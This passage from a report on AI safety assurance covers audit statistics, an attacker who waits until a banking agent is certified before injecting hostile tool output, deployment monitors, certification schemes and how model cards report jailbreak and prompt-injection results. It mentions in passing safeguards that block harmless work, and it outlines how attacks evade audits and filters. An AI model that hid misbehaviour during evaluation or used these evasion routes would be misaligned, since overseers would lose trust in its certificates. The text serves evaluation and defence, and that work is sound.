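An experiment with simulated faults shows why this condition matters. Zhou and colleagues used a set of science questions to create systems that did badly on chemistry to varying degrees. Auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed the faulty systems. The statistics were correct, since the systems had passed those particular audits, but a reader could easily have mistaken the pass for robustness. An auditor who already knew where the fault was needed only about 15 to 25 cases to detect it.

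Even a perfect auditor of this kind would miss many jailbreaks. The guarantee covers only groups above the minimum size, which was 5% in the experiments. A jailbreak that appears in one message in a million hardly changes the average for any such group, so the chatbot could pass even if that jailbreak always works. An auditor can choose a smaller minimum, but finding rarer failures takes more testing. The experiments also measured accuracy on science questions, images and medical notes rather than resistance to attack. The method works best for finding broad gaps, such as a whole subject that the developer's refusal training left out.

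### An attacker who waits

Certification is also limited because a system may behave differently once the auditor leaves. Some car makers, for example, fitted devices that kept emissions low during official tests and let them rise on the road. Singh asks what a statistical certificate is worth when an attacker can rig an AI agent in a similar way.

The attacker in this analysis has continuing access to part of the agent's surroundings, such as the text that its tools return. The attacker does nothing during the assessment and starts interfering once the evaluator certifies the system. No test can detect the attacker before certification, because everything the evaluator sees until then has exactly the same probabilities as it would with no attacker.

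Singh calculates how much harm this allows. Suppose that certification permits H further tasks without inspection. An active attacker causes a violation in a share v of tasks, compared with a share p when there is no attack. The evaluator certifies unattacked systems with probability at least 1 − γ, since a test that never certifies anything would be useless. The expected number of extra violations is then at least:

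H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

For example, if an attack raises the violation rate from 0% to 50% and the evaluator certifies 95% of unattacked systems, the attacker can expect to cause at least 47.5 extra violations in the next 100 tasks. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

A stricter test doesn't reduce this number if it still certifies unattacked systems as often as before. It can also require far more trials. In one of Singh's settings, ruling out a violation rate one percentage point above the reference rate would take about 22,942 trials on average, compared with the 40 allotted. The evaluator would learn more about how the system behaves during the assessment, but an attacker could still begin the day after.

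Singh tested the idea on a simulated banking agent from AgentDojo. The agent earned its certificate in all 48 runs. Each run then split into two four-task continuations, one with the attacker active and one with it inactive. The active attacker caused 96 violations in 192 tasks, and there were none in the 191 tasks that finished with the attacker inactive.

Attackers may not know when certification happens. In a further experiment, Singh hid certification from a language model acting as the attacker and gave it only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was still going on. The hints raised violations from 1.41 to 2.07 per run of eight tasks after certification. However, when Singh filled in missing outcomes in the way least favourable to this finding, the difference shrank to 0.28 and could have been due to chance. Attackers can probably exploit imperfect information, but this experiment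 is weaker evidence than the one with a visible certificate.

### Whether the two results conflict

Zhou and colleagues prove that passing an audit can certify robustness, and Singh proves that a certified system can still be open to heavy losses. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about time. Zhou and colleagues assume that the system's chance of failing on a given input stays constant, so any failing group is there for the auditor to find from the start. Singh's attacker changes that chance after the audit, when there was no failing group to find. Even an ideal auditor would therefore pass the system correctly, but the verdict would no longer hold after the attack.

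Singh makes the same point about the certificate in his analysis, which also uses a betting-style test. The certificate's error guarantee applies to systems with a high violation rate during assessment, and a waiting attacker keeps the rate low until the assessment ends. The guarantee remains true, but it doesn't cover later operation.

Waiting may also be less useful to the attacker if the company can withdraw the certificate, keeps inspecting the agent's work or cuts off the attacker's access. Singh tested a monitor that runs during deployment and permanently stops the agent once it accumulates more violations than the reference rate would explain. Against an attacker who knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading, the monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks. Part of this reduction came from stopping the agent, which completed only about half of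 its tasks. Among the tasks it carried out, the violation rate fell from 50% to about 31%. The monitor never stopped an agent in the 48 runs without an active attack.

Monitoring works only if the company can recognise violations reliably and respond before the harm is irreversible. It suits a banking agent whose mistakes show up in the accounts. It is less useful against someone seeking weapons instructions, because detecting the violation after the chatbot has answered is too late.

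### What a report of failed attacks should state

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the same attack would have succeeded against a weak system. Readers need enough information to judge whether it would have.

| What to state | What readers cannot judge without it |
|---|---|
| The rule, and what counted as breaking it | Whether a failure for the attacker was a success for the rule |
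| The version, settings, active safeguards and date | Whether the result applies to the product they use |
| The testers' skills, hours and access | Which real attackers the result covers |
| Which system the testers designed the attacks for, and whether they could adapt them | Whether the test was static or adaptive |
| The number of different attacks, and of repeats of each | How many independent trials there were |
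| The rule for stopping, and every attempt made | Whether the testers chose a flattering moment to stop |
| How often the same attacks worked with the safeguard off | Whether the safeguard or the weakness of the attacks explains the failures |
| An upper bound on the success rate, and the pool of attacks it covers | How much risk the result leaves open |

Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs test gives the software versions, the number of scenarios and repeats, the older model used to develop the attacks (Opus 4.7), and the result with the safeguard off. With these details, readers can see how little the absence of successful attacks shows about Auto Mode. The account does not give the testers' hours or experience, how often the attacks worked on Opus 4.7, or how many candidates the testers discarded before settling on 72. The attacks' failure against newer models would be more impressive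 if they had beaten Opus 4.7 nearly every time than if they had barely worked on it.

Reports could also include direct evidence of the red team's ability. The company can plant a weakness in a version of the system, give that version to the testers without telling them where the weakness is, and record whether they find it and how long they take. If they miss it, their failure to break the real product is little evidence that the product is secure. If they find it, that failure is better evidence, but only about weaknesses that are roughly as hard to find.

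Some details need to be kept from attackers, but that does not justify leaving out most of what the table lists. An attacker learns almost nothing from reading that three experienced testers spent 200 hours on a product, tried 90 different methods and stopped on a date fixed in advance, but a buyer can use all of it.

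## Compliance checklists and certificates

Many buyers ask a supplier for a certificate, or send a questionnaire and count the boxes ticked, without ever seeing a red-team report. Auditors of computer products, company accounts and government networks have relied on such documents for decades. Their methods all distinguish between having a safeguard, which they usually call a control, and having one that works, but not all of them require anyone to attack the safeguard.

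### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and the US developed it so that companies selling to governments would have to meet only one set of standards. The vendor writes a Security Target, which lists the product's security functions and conditions of use. An accredited laboratory tests the product against it, and a national body issues the certificate.

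The standard catalogues functional and assurance requirements separately. Functional requirements cover what the product does, such as how it checks a user's identity. Assurance requirements cover how the developer built it and how the laboratory examined it. For the hardware chain's chatbot, "the filter checks every reply" would be a functional requirement, and "the laboratory has tested the filter against its design documents" would be an assurance requirement.

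Vendors usually choose one of seven packages of assurance requirements, called Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). Each package includes a vulnerability analysis, in which the evaluators look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The standard grades attackers by their "attack potential", a score that combines the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. Attack potential is a practical version of cost(a) in the formula for robustness.

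| Level | Official description | Attack potential the product has to resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | High |
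| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | High |

Common Criteria therefore includes an adaptive attacker, but one of limited strength. At EAL4, for example, evaluators study the product's design and devise attacks for it. At EAL1, they mostly work from publicly known weaknesses, which is closer to a static test.

### Why a higher level does not mean a more secure product

A level indicates how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, not how secure the product is. The vendor chooses which security functions to include in the Security Target, so two products at the same level may do very different things. For example, a chatbot with no weapons filter, whose target covered only its login page, could earn a higher level than a chatbot whose target covered its weapons filter.

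Vendors can also add individual requirements to a level, and a plus sign marks the addition. A smart card at EAL4+ may have had to resist attackers with high attack potential, whereas an ordinary EAL5 product has to resist only those with moderate potential. A buyer who compared only the numbers would wrongly rank the EAL5 product as more resistant to attack.

The conditions of use that a certificate assumes matter as much as its assurance level. Microsoft obtained EAL4+ certificates for several versions of Windows, including Windows XP. The evaluation assumed that every system Windows communicated with was under the same management and security policy. A computer connected to the open internet does not meet that condition, and Microsoft kept publishing patches for security flaws in the certified versions. The certificates could be accurate and still give most customers little information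 about whether Windows would withstand the attackers they faced.

The ROCA flaw shows that certification can miss a serious weakness. In 2017, researchers found that many smart cards generated weak RSA keys, the pairs of numbers that protect encrypted messages and digital signatures. For common key lengths, an attacker who had a card's public key could afford to compute the private one. The manufacturer had designed its own method of generating keys and had not published it, so outside cryptographers had not analysed it. The German laboratory TÜViT nevertheless approved the method, and BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, issued Common Criteria certificates for the affected products.

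According to the Security Target, the cards generated keys with the standard algorithm, but they did not. The certificates were therefore wrong about which control was present and gave false assurance about its strength. Neither BSI nor its French counterpart, ANSSI, revoked them after the flaw became public. BSI held that it can withdraw a certificate only if it issued it on a mistaken basis, such as incorrect evidence, and that people should expect any certificate to lose validity as new attacks appear. A buyer who checked only for a certificate could have bought a vulnerable card even after the attack was known.

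Governments have since reduced their reliance on the levels. Under a 2014 agreement, participating countries recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, or when the evaluation follows a shared list of requirements for that type of product. The US now accepts only evaluations based on such lists. Shared lists make products easier to compare because vendors no longer choose their own requirements, but they help against attackers only if they cover the attacks that matter.

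### Design and operation in financial audits

Financial auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. A 2004 auditing standard published by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, has separate headings for testing each. *AS 2201*, the current standard for US public companies, keeps the distinction. It is issued by the PCAOB, the board that oversees those companies' auditors. Guidance from the AICPA (2019), the accountants' professional body, also defines an audit of internal control over financial reporting as covering both design and operating effectiveness.

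A control's design is effective if the control would prevent or detect serious errors and fraud when competent people carry it out as prescribed. Its operation is effective if competent people actually carry it out that way. Suppose a company requires two managers to sign every payment over £10,000. An auditor tests the design by considering whether two signatures would stop a false payment, and tests the operation by checking whether the right managers signed a sample of large payments.

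Either part can fail while the other works. The second manager might sign blank forms, which defeats a sensible rule. Or both managers might follow the rule while a bookkeeper steals £18,000 in two payments of £9,000.

The bookkeeper is an adaptive attacker who knows the control and works around it. A good auditor may notice this gap, since the standard requires auditors to consider the risk of fraud. But auditors do not normally try to steal the money, so they do not measure how often a determined employee would succeed.

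A chatbot's filter can have the same kind of design failure. If it checks each reply separately, it may work as planned on every reply and still miss weapons instructions that an attacker has spread across twenty replies. Logs showing that the filter ran all year would be good evidence that it was operating but would not reveal this problem.

### The three-part test for US federal systems

When US federal agencies assess the security controls on their computer systems, they should determine whether the controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome" in meeting the system's security and privacy requirements, according to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*. The same test appears in NIST's *Guide for Assessing the Security Controls in Federal Information Systems* (SP 800-53A), which NIST (2022) has since updated.

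For the chatbot, correct implementation means engineers have installed the filter and connected it to every route a customer can use. The filter operates as intended if it blocks the messages its designers meant it to block. The desired outcome is that nobody gets weapons instructions.

The test of outcome could cover robustness, but only if the requirement specifies which attackers the control must withstand. Otherwise, an assessor might find no weapons instructions in last month's conversations and conclude that the control is producing the desired outcome, even though there may have been no skilled attempts to get them that month.

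NIST's catalogue of federal controls lists penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, as a separate control. The standard selection includes it only for high-impact systems, where a security failure could do severe damage. An agency can therefore fully assess a less sensitive system without anyone trying to break into it.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's rules for the most advanced AI models explicitly require robustness in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. In a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, its chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. The chapter covers models rather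 than finished products, so it might apply to the company that supplies the hardware chain's model but not to the chain.

Signing the Code is voluntary. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as the default way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models, which came into force on 2 August 2025. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

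Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations (the Code's term for safeguards) to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Other clauses deal with whether mitigations are present, and Appendix 3.3 covers presence and robustness in separate points.

| Clause | What a company that signs has to do | What the clause concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 5.1 | Use safeguards that are robust enough under attack | Robustness |
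| Appendix 3.3, point 1 | Assess how far safeguards work as planned | Presence |
| Appendix 3.3, point 2 | Assess how far people or models can circumvent, deactivate or subvert them | Robustness |
| Appendix 3.3, point 3 | Consider how likely their effectiveness is to change | How long a finding will remain true |
| Measure 7.3 | Describe all safety mitigations, how they meet Measure 5.1, and their limitations | Presence and robustness, as reported by the company |
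| Appendix 4.1 | Use basic security controls, such as multi-factor authentication and software updates | Presence |
| Appendix 4.5 | Test network and physical security, including by red teaming | Robustness against theft and sabotage |

The Code does not define "sufficiently". Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, allows a safety margin in case attackers get round its safeguards, and justifies its decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. Two signatories could therefore accept very different attack success rates. The right limit depends on what the model can do and who can use it, although a fixed limit would be easier to enforce. For example, a 5% success rate might be tolerable for attacks that elicit rude jokes but not for those that elicit help with biological weapons.

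The Code is much more specific about people who might steal a model, and its description of them is usable as a threat model. The company has to name the attackers its security should stop, including outside groups with no government backing. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

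It gives no comparable budget for someone trying to jailbreak a model. Evaluators must be as good as likely misusers at drawing out a model's capabilities, but this requirement mainly concerns measuring what the model can do. Measure 5.1 would be easier to check if Samwald and colleagues had required companies to state an attacker's budget for each kind of misuse, as they did for theft.

The measure requires companies to consider how they release a model. If a model's weights are public, a test that used only cleverly worded messages would therefore leave out the fine-tuning attacks that the Code names.

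The requirements for testers would also rule out a token evaluation. Evaluation teams need relevant expertise, enough time and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Companies normally have to use independent evaluators too, unless they search and cannot find qualified ones.

Another exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must not score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks, create materially different risk scenarios, or have any known difference, including in its safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. This saves companies from repeating tests on trivial updates. But a company may not know that an update has weakened a safeguard until someone tests that safeguard, especially if another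 layer masks the change, as the classifiers around the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra did. A company relying on the exception should at least repeat its presence tests with each layer switched off.

### Other AI laws and standards

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. It does not specify a result that a model has to achieve. A developer could find many jailbreaks and still meet the duty to test, although it would also have to mitigate the risks.

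Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article uses "robustness" mainly for resilience to errors and faults, and deals with deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. A supplier could therefore present good "robustness" results that cover only typing errors and faulty data. A buyer should ask whether the tests included deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

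ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Certification requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, among other things. It applies to the organisation's management system rather than to a particular model. A certificate is reasonable evidence that someone at the company is responsible for the chatbot's weapons rule, but very weak evidence that the rule would withstand a few days of attacks.

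Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) summarises one principle of the UK government's voluntary code on AI cybersecurity: organisations should create an audit trail and design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. An assessor can confirm that an audit trail exists by looking at it, but confirming that a system can withstand attacks requires attacking it, not just reading its design document.

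A company that advertises compliance with NIST AI 800-1 is referring to a draft of voluntary guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). "Dual-use" models can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. NIST invited comments on this second draft until 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the consultation as still being processed.

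### Scoring what companies promise

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which explain how they intend to manage the most serious risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

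Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework, so that score deserves some caution. The median was 18% and the lowest score was Cohere's 8%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 51%. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that the team had assessed.

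Stelling and colleagues explain that they based these scores only on the companies' frameworks. They assessed whether each framework included a commitment, not whether the company kept it or whether the planned process was any good, so the scores don't rate how safe the companies' models are. The claim that a policy calls for a safeguard is the weakest of the five presence claims, and even a perfect score would not show that the safeguard exists.

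A rough sorting of the 65 criteria by what earns the points shows how few of them concern evidence that safeguards work:

| What earns the points | Number of criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A stated risk, threshold, plan or process | 42 | The framework sets a maximum acceptable level of risk |
| A role, committee, audit or practice that the framework describes | 17 | The company has an executive risk officer |
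| Proof, evidence or outside verification that safeguards are strong enough | 6 | Experiments show that refusal training will reach a target for resisting jailbreaks |

Even in the last group, a company can earn some of the marks by describing how it will collect the evidence rather than by reporting test results. The 17 criteria in the middle row concern how the company is organised, not whether a model's safeguards are switched on. Under the criterion for safeguards against misuse, a company gets credit for precisely defined measures whether it has implemented them or only plans to.

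The companies scored poorly on the criteria closest to robustness. None scored above 25% for proof that its safeguards against misuse would be strong enough, or above 10% for setting a numerical standard for those safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without such a standard, outsiders cannot tell whether a poor red-team result breaks the company's promise.

An audit commitment can also be narrower than its name suggests. Anthropic scored 75% on the criterion for external auditors because it promised outside reviews about once a year. But the framework limited those reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so reviewers could confirm that Anthropic had followed its procedures without judging whether its safeguards worked.

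Companies may prefer vague promises as laws begin to penalize broken ones. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. A company that promises a jailbreak rate below 1% takes on a legal risk that a company promising "appropriate safeguards" largely avoids. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, but argue that accountability is part of a framework's purpose. Regulators could reduce the incentive to be vague by setting the standard themselves or requiring every company to choose a measurable one.

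### What checklists are good for

Checklists are an easy way to find out, without a red team, that something basic is missing. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company's framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. Six other companies had promised to publish frameworks and had not done so.

The same applies to technical safeguards. If the hardware chain forgot to connect the filter to its phone app, an inspector with a list of routes could find the mistake in an afternoon, while specialists hired to attack the website might spend weeks on sophisticated methods and never open the app. It makes sense to inspect first, so that experts don't waste time trying to break a filter that is switched off.

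Checklists are also easy to reuse. An inspector can go through the same list after every update, and a buyer can send it to ten suppliers. This works best for factual items, such as whether staff accounts use multi-factor authentication. Items that need judgement are harder to score consistently, so Stelling and colleagues had two more researchers review the initial scores and published the reasons for all 780.

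Certificates, by contrast, can be expensive and slow. A Common Criteria evaluation often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and critics complain that some products are obsolete by the time the vendor finishes the paperwork. AI companies may replace a model within months, so a similar process could easily produce certificates for models no longer in use.

Insurance data are one way to check whether basic controls reduce harm. Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed certificate, covers five kinds of control, including firewalls, software updates and malware protection. The government promotes it partly on the grounds that organisations with these controls make far fewer cyber insurance claims. This is encouraging evidence because claims reflect actual losses rather than paperwork.

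Organisations that apply for the certificate differ from those that don't. They may already have a competent IT manager, who would have prevented many incidents anyway. They may also be in industries that criminals attack less often. A simple comparison of insurance claims would attribute the effects of these differences to the certificate. A fairer comparison would match organisations by size, industry and previous claims. Alternatively, researchers could offer help with certification to a randomly chosen group and compare its later losses with everyone else's.

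Even a large, real effect would not fully carry over to AI. Many criminals try the same well-known methods on thousands of organisations and move on when they fail, so basic controls can stop them. Similarly, a chatbot's refusal stops someone who asks once for weapons instructions and gives up, but that protection may not last once an expert publishes a working jailbreak.

A checklist can also cover attacks. The hardware chain could add the item "How often did a team that knew the filter's design get past it in 20 days of trying?" The inspector would have to write down a number, a date and the team's name. If the form has only a box for "filter tested", the inspector will tick it even if the team broke the filter.

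## What model cards and system cards report

A system card can report numbers that a tick box leaves out. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra runs to about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine AI companies for comparing disclosures and finding gaps. But even a long card may not make clear whether a constraint is present or how well it withstands attack. To judge either, a reader needs to know what each test measured and which safeguards were running at the time.

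### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports separate results for challenging prompts, static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks (attacks that continue over several messages) and prompt injection.

The challenging prompts are conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use that earlier OpenAI models did not handle well. The score is the share of cases in which the model stays within OpenAI's safety policies. Of the four, this is the closest to a presence test, but the cases are harder than plain violations. OpenAI introduced these prompts because its models did so well on the older, easier tests that scores no longer showed much progress. It has retired two older prompt injection tests for the same reason.

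A test that every model passes can't rank models, but it can still show that an update has broken something. SecureBio's screening-evasion benchmark, on which GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, showed a regression in the early version of GPT-6.2.

For the static test, OpenAI had AI attackers write a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity. One attacker, which OpenAI had not used to produce training data, wrote half of them. Results on that half help show whether Astra has learned to do more than recognise the attacks in its training. OpenAI reports a 95% confidence interval for each refusal rate.

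The multi-turn attackers adapt their strategy to Astra's answers. OpenAI reports the results by number of attempts. For a budget of n attempts, Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This curve is the closest the card comes to reporting V(b), the success rate of the best attack within a budget b, but it gives only a lower bound.

Measured resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on how attempts are counted. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, averaged over single queries. Gray Swan, using 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 3%, so repetition explains part of the difference. The rest may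 come from Gray Swan's choice of attacks and scenarios.

Unlike OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Gray Swan's test had safeguards enabled, but it covered only prompt injection.

### Headings that change between releases

A buyer would have trouble following one of these measures through OpenAI's later cards. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from 7 October, has a heading for multi-turn jailbreaks but none for static ones. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and came out on 26 October, has a single heading for jailbreaks.

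The safeguards sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, include threat modelling, with a part on biological and chemical threats. Mowshowitz lists jailbreak robustness under two later headings in the same chapter. This arrangement is sensible because it describes the attackers the company had in mind next to the results.

Scores under the same heading in different cards may not be comparable. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare new scores with those in old cards, because its policies, datasets and graders change. It reruns earlier models to provide a fair comparison, but readers then depend on its choice of which models to rerun.

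Some figures in cards show only how much a safeguard blocks. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. This is good evidence that the safeguards are on, but it doesn't measure how many attacks got through, and the amount blocked can rise because the filter stops more harmless work. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards could inconvenience legitimate users and that it was still strengthening them against adaptive attacks.

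### xAI's cards beside OpenAI's

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, reports jailbreak results as a few percentages. The table compares the Astra card with xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| | GPT-6 Astra (September) | Grok 4.5 (July) | Grok 4.6 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards listed | Refusal training, classifiers, monitors, access controls | Refusal training and system prompts; filters "may" be added | Refusal training and system prompts; filters in some products |
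| Requests without a jailbreak | Safe-response rates on difficult conversations | 1.1% of harmful requests answered | 0.93% answered |
| Static attacks | Refusal rates by subject, with confidence intervals | 0.73% answered, with single-message and longer attacks combined | 0.04% on xAI's standard set; 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public test |
| Adaptive attacks, with effort | Multi-turn attackers; results by number of attempts | No separate result; no effort stated | 1.0% on long attacks; no effort stated |
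| Outside testers | Private red-teaming companies; Gray Swan for prompt injection | None named for jailbreaks | None named for jailbreaks; others checked cyber abilities |
| Configuration attacked | Model alone for jailbreaks; safeguards on for Gray Swan | Final deployed model; active filters not specified | "Production safeguards", although these vary by product |

The entries on filters are about whether a constraint is present. If the hardware chain bought Grok 4.6 through xAI's API, it could not tell from the card whether the filters against weapons requests would cover its chatbot. It would have to ask xAI or test the chatbot itself.

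Grok 4.6 did better than Grok 4.5 on one static test and worse on the other. The share of harmful requests answered fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on xAI's standard jailbreaks but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT. xAI might have trained the new model on attacks like those in its own set, or the two tests might respond differently to some other change. The first result alone would suggest that the model had become about 18 times harder to break.

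An older result shows how weak some jailbreak tests are. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that, with its reasoning mode on, the model answered 7% of harmful requests, but only 2% when xAI added a jailbreak, possibly because the jailbreak made the requests look more suspicious. An attacker can leave the jailbreak out, so the 2% figure understates what even an unskilled attacker could achieve.

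### The mitigation gap

FAR.AI argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that developers should report results from both before and after they add safeguards, which it calls mitigations. The first result shows how much dangerous help the model could give if the safeguards failed. The second shows how much of that help a user can get with the safeguards in place, including by attacking them.

Suppose a company reports only that its chatbot gives no useful weapons instructions, and the reason is that the model knows too little chemistry. If the company puts a more knowledgeable model behind the same untested safeguards next year, it could create a serious risk. If a company instead reports only what its model knows, readers can't judge what the public can get out of the product.

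FAR.AI illustrated the argument with four models that are now several generations old. It used a multiple-choice chemistry test to estimate their knowledge, then turned the questions into dangerous requests and counted how many each model answered.

| Model | Chemistry score | Dangerous requests answered | FAR.AI's tentative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Safe to offer online if OpenAI protects the weights |
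| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | Lower risk |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | Lower risk |

o1 and GPT-4o look equally risky if judged only by their chemistry scores. Counting only answered requests makes o1 look the same as Claude and Gemini, although its weights would be more dangerous if stolen. FAR.AI chose its pass marks arbitrarily and had no access to versions without safeguards, so these interpretations are only illustrative. It also doesn't report adding jailbreaks to the requests, so the third column is closer to a test of whether safeguards are present, and a full account would need another column for results under attack.

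Companies differed in whether they published results with safeguards on, off, or both. According to FAR.AI, OpenAI published both for o1. Anthropic tested the abilities of Claude 3 and 3.5 on "low-refusal" versions, a term it did not clearly define, and published no results with safeguards on. Google published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Anyone using these results to compare Claude with Gemini would have been comparing an unprotected model with a protected one.

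xAI made a mistake of this kind in July 2026. The first version of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, dated 14 July, compared models on CyberGym, a test of their ability to exploit known software flaws. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% with its safeguards off. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 0.0%, and a footnote explained that it had refused every task. Six days later, xAI replaced the zero with 78.1%, a result without safeguards from Anthropic's own card. Opus had not changed, but a gap of 80 percentage points had shrunk to about two.

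OpenAI did publish both kinds of figure for Astra's ability to write exploits. A buyer can infer from the wide gap between them that a jailbreak past the ordinary safeguards could be very valuable to an attacker.

### Two findings about Grok 4.5

xAI reports that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of requests it should have refused while under attack, and concludes that the model "stays robust". In the week of 13 July, researchers at FAR.AI attacked the same model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report that 63 of their 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks were universal, which they define as succeeding on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five subjects. They estimate that an attacker using their toolkit would spend about $58 to find one.

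Both figures can be correct because xAI reports an average and Timm and colleagues count the most successful attacks. Suppose that the five subjects have equal numbers of requests, that each of the 63 universal jailbreaks works on 75% of requests in one subject and never in the others, and that the remaining 937 jailbreaks never work. The average success rate is then:

63/1,000 × 75% × 1/5 ≈ 0.9%

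That is close to xAI's 0.73%, but an attacker who finds one of the 63 jailbreaks can get answers to three quarters of the requests in a subject. The actual average in FAR.AI's test was probably higher, since jailbreaks that succeed on fewer than 75% of requests can still work sometimes.

The tests differed in other ways. Timm and colleagues asked only about weapons and cyberattacks, whereas xAI doesn't limit its jailbreak result to those subjects. Timm's team adapted public techniques instead of copying them, because developers often block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. The active filters and the standards for a harmful answer may have differed too. xAI doesn't state how many attacks it used, how many times it tried each one or how long its testers worked, so outsiders can't tell how much each difference contributed.

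FAR.AI's result is more relevant to someone worried about weapons, since an attacker needs only one working jailbreak. Even if xAI's percentage is accurate, it does not support the conclusion that Grok 4.5 is robust. Some attacks succeeded even though Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the model's answers. xAI could make its figure much more informative by adding the success rate of its single best attack.

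Timm and colleagues also had experts assemble 500 jailbreaks from the same set of techniques, and tested the same attacks on three other companies' models.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Results varied by subject as well as by model. The expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other subjects, they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. xAI had evidently improved the model's resistance in biology, but a single percentage for all subjects would hide both that improvement and the remaining weaknesses.

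xAI's own cyber test ranks two of these models the other way round. On HackerBench, which mixes harmful, borderline and harmless tasks, xAI found that Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of the requests it should refuse and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%, each with its maker's standard safeguards. Part of the gap may reflect policy, since xAI decided which borderline requests a model should refuse and OpenAI may permit some of them. Still, a buyer who took HackerBench as a guide to resistance under attack would choose the model that FAR.AI found far easier to break.

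Despite the zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI presents its test only as a minimum standard.

### Naming the attacks a model has trained against

*The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether training a model against some attacks protects it against others. The researchers ran an attacking model and a defending model against each other and retrained both. Within three rounds, the attacker's success rate fell to a level the researchers considered safe.

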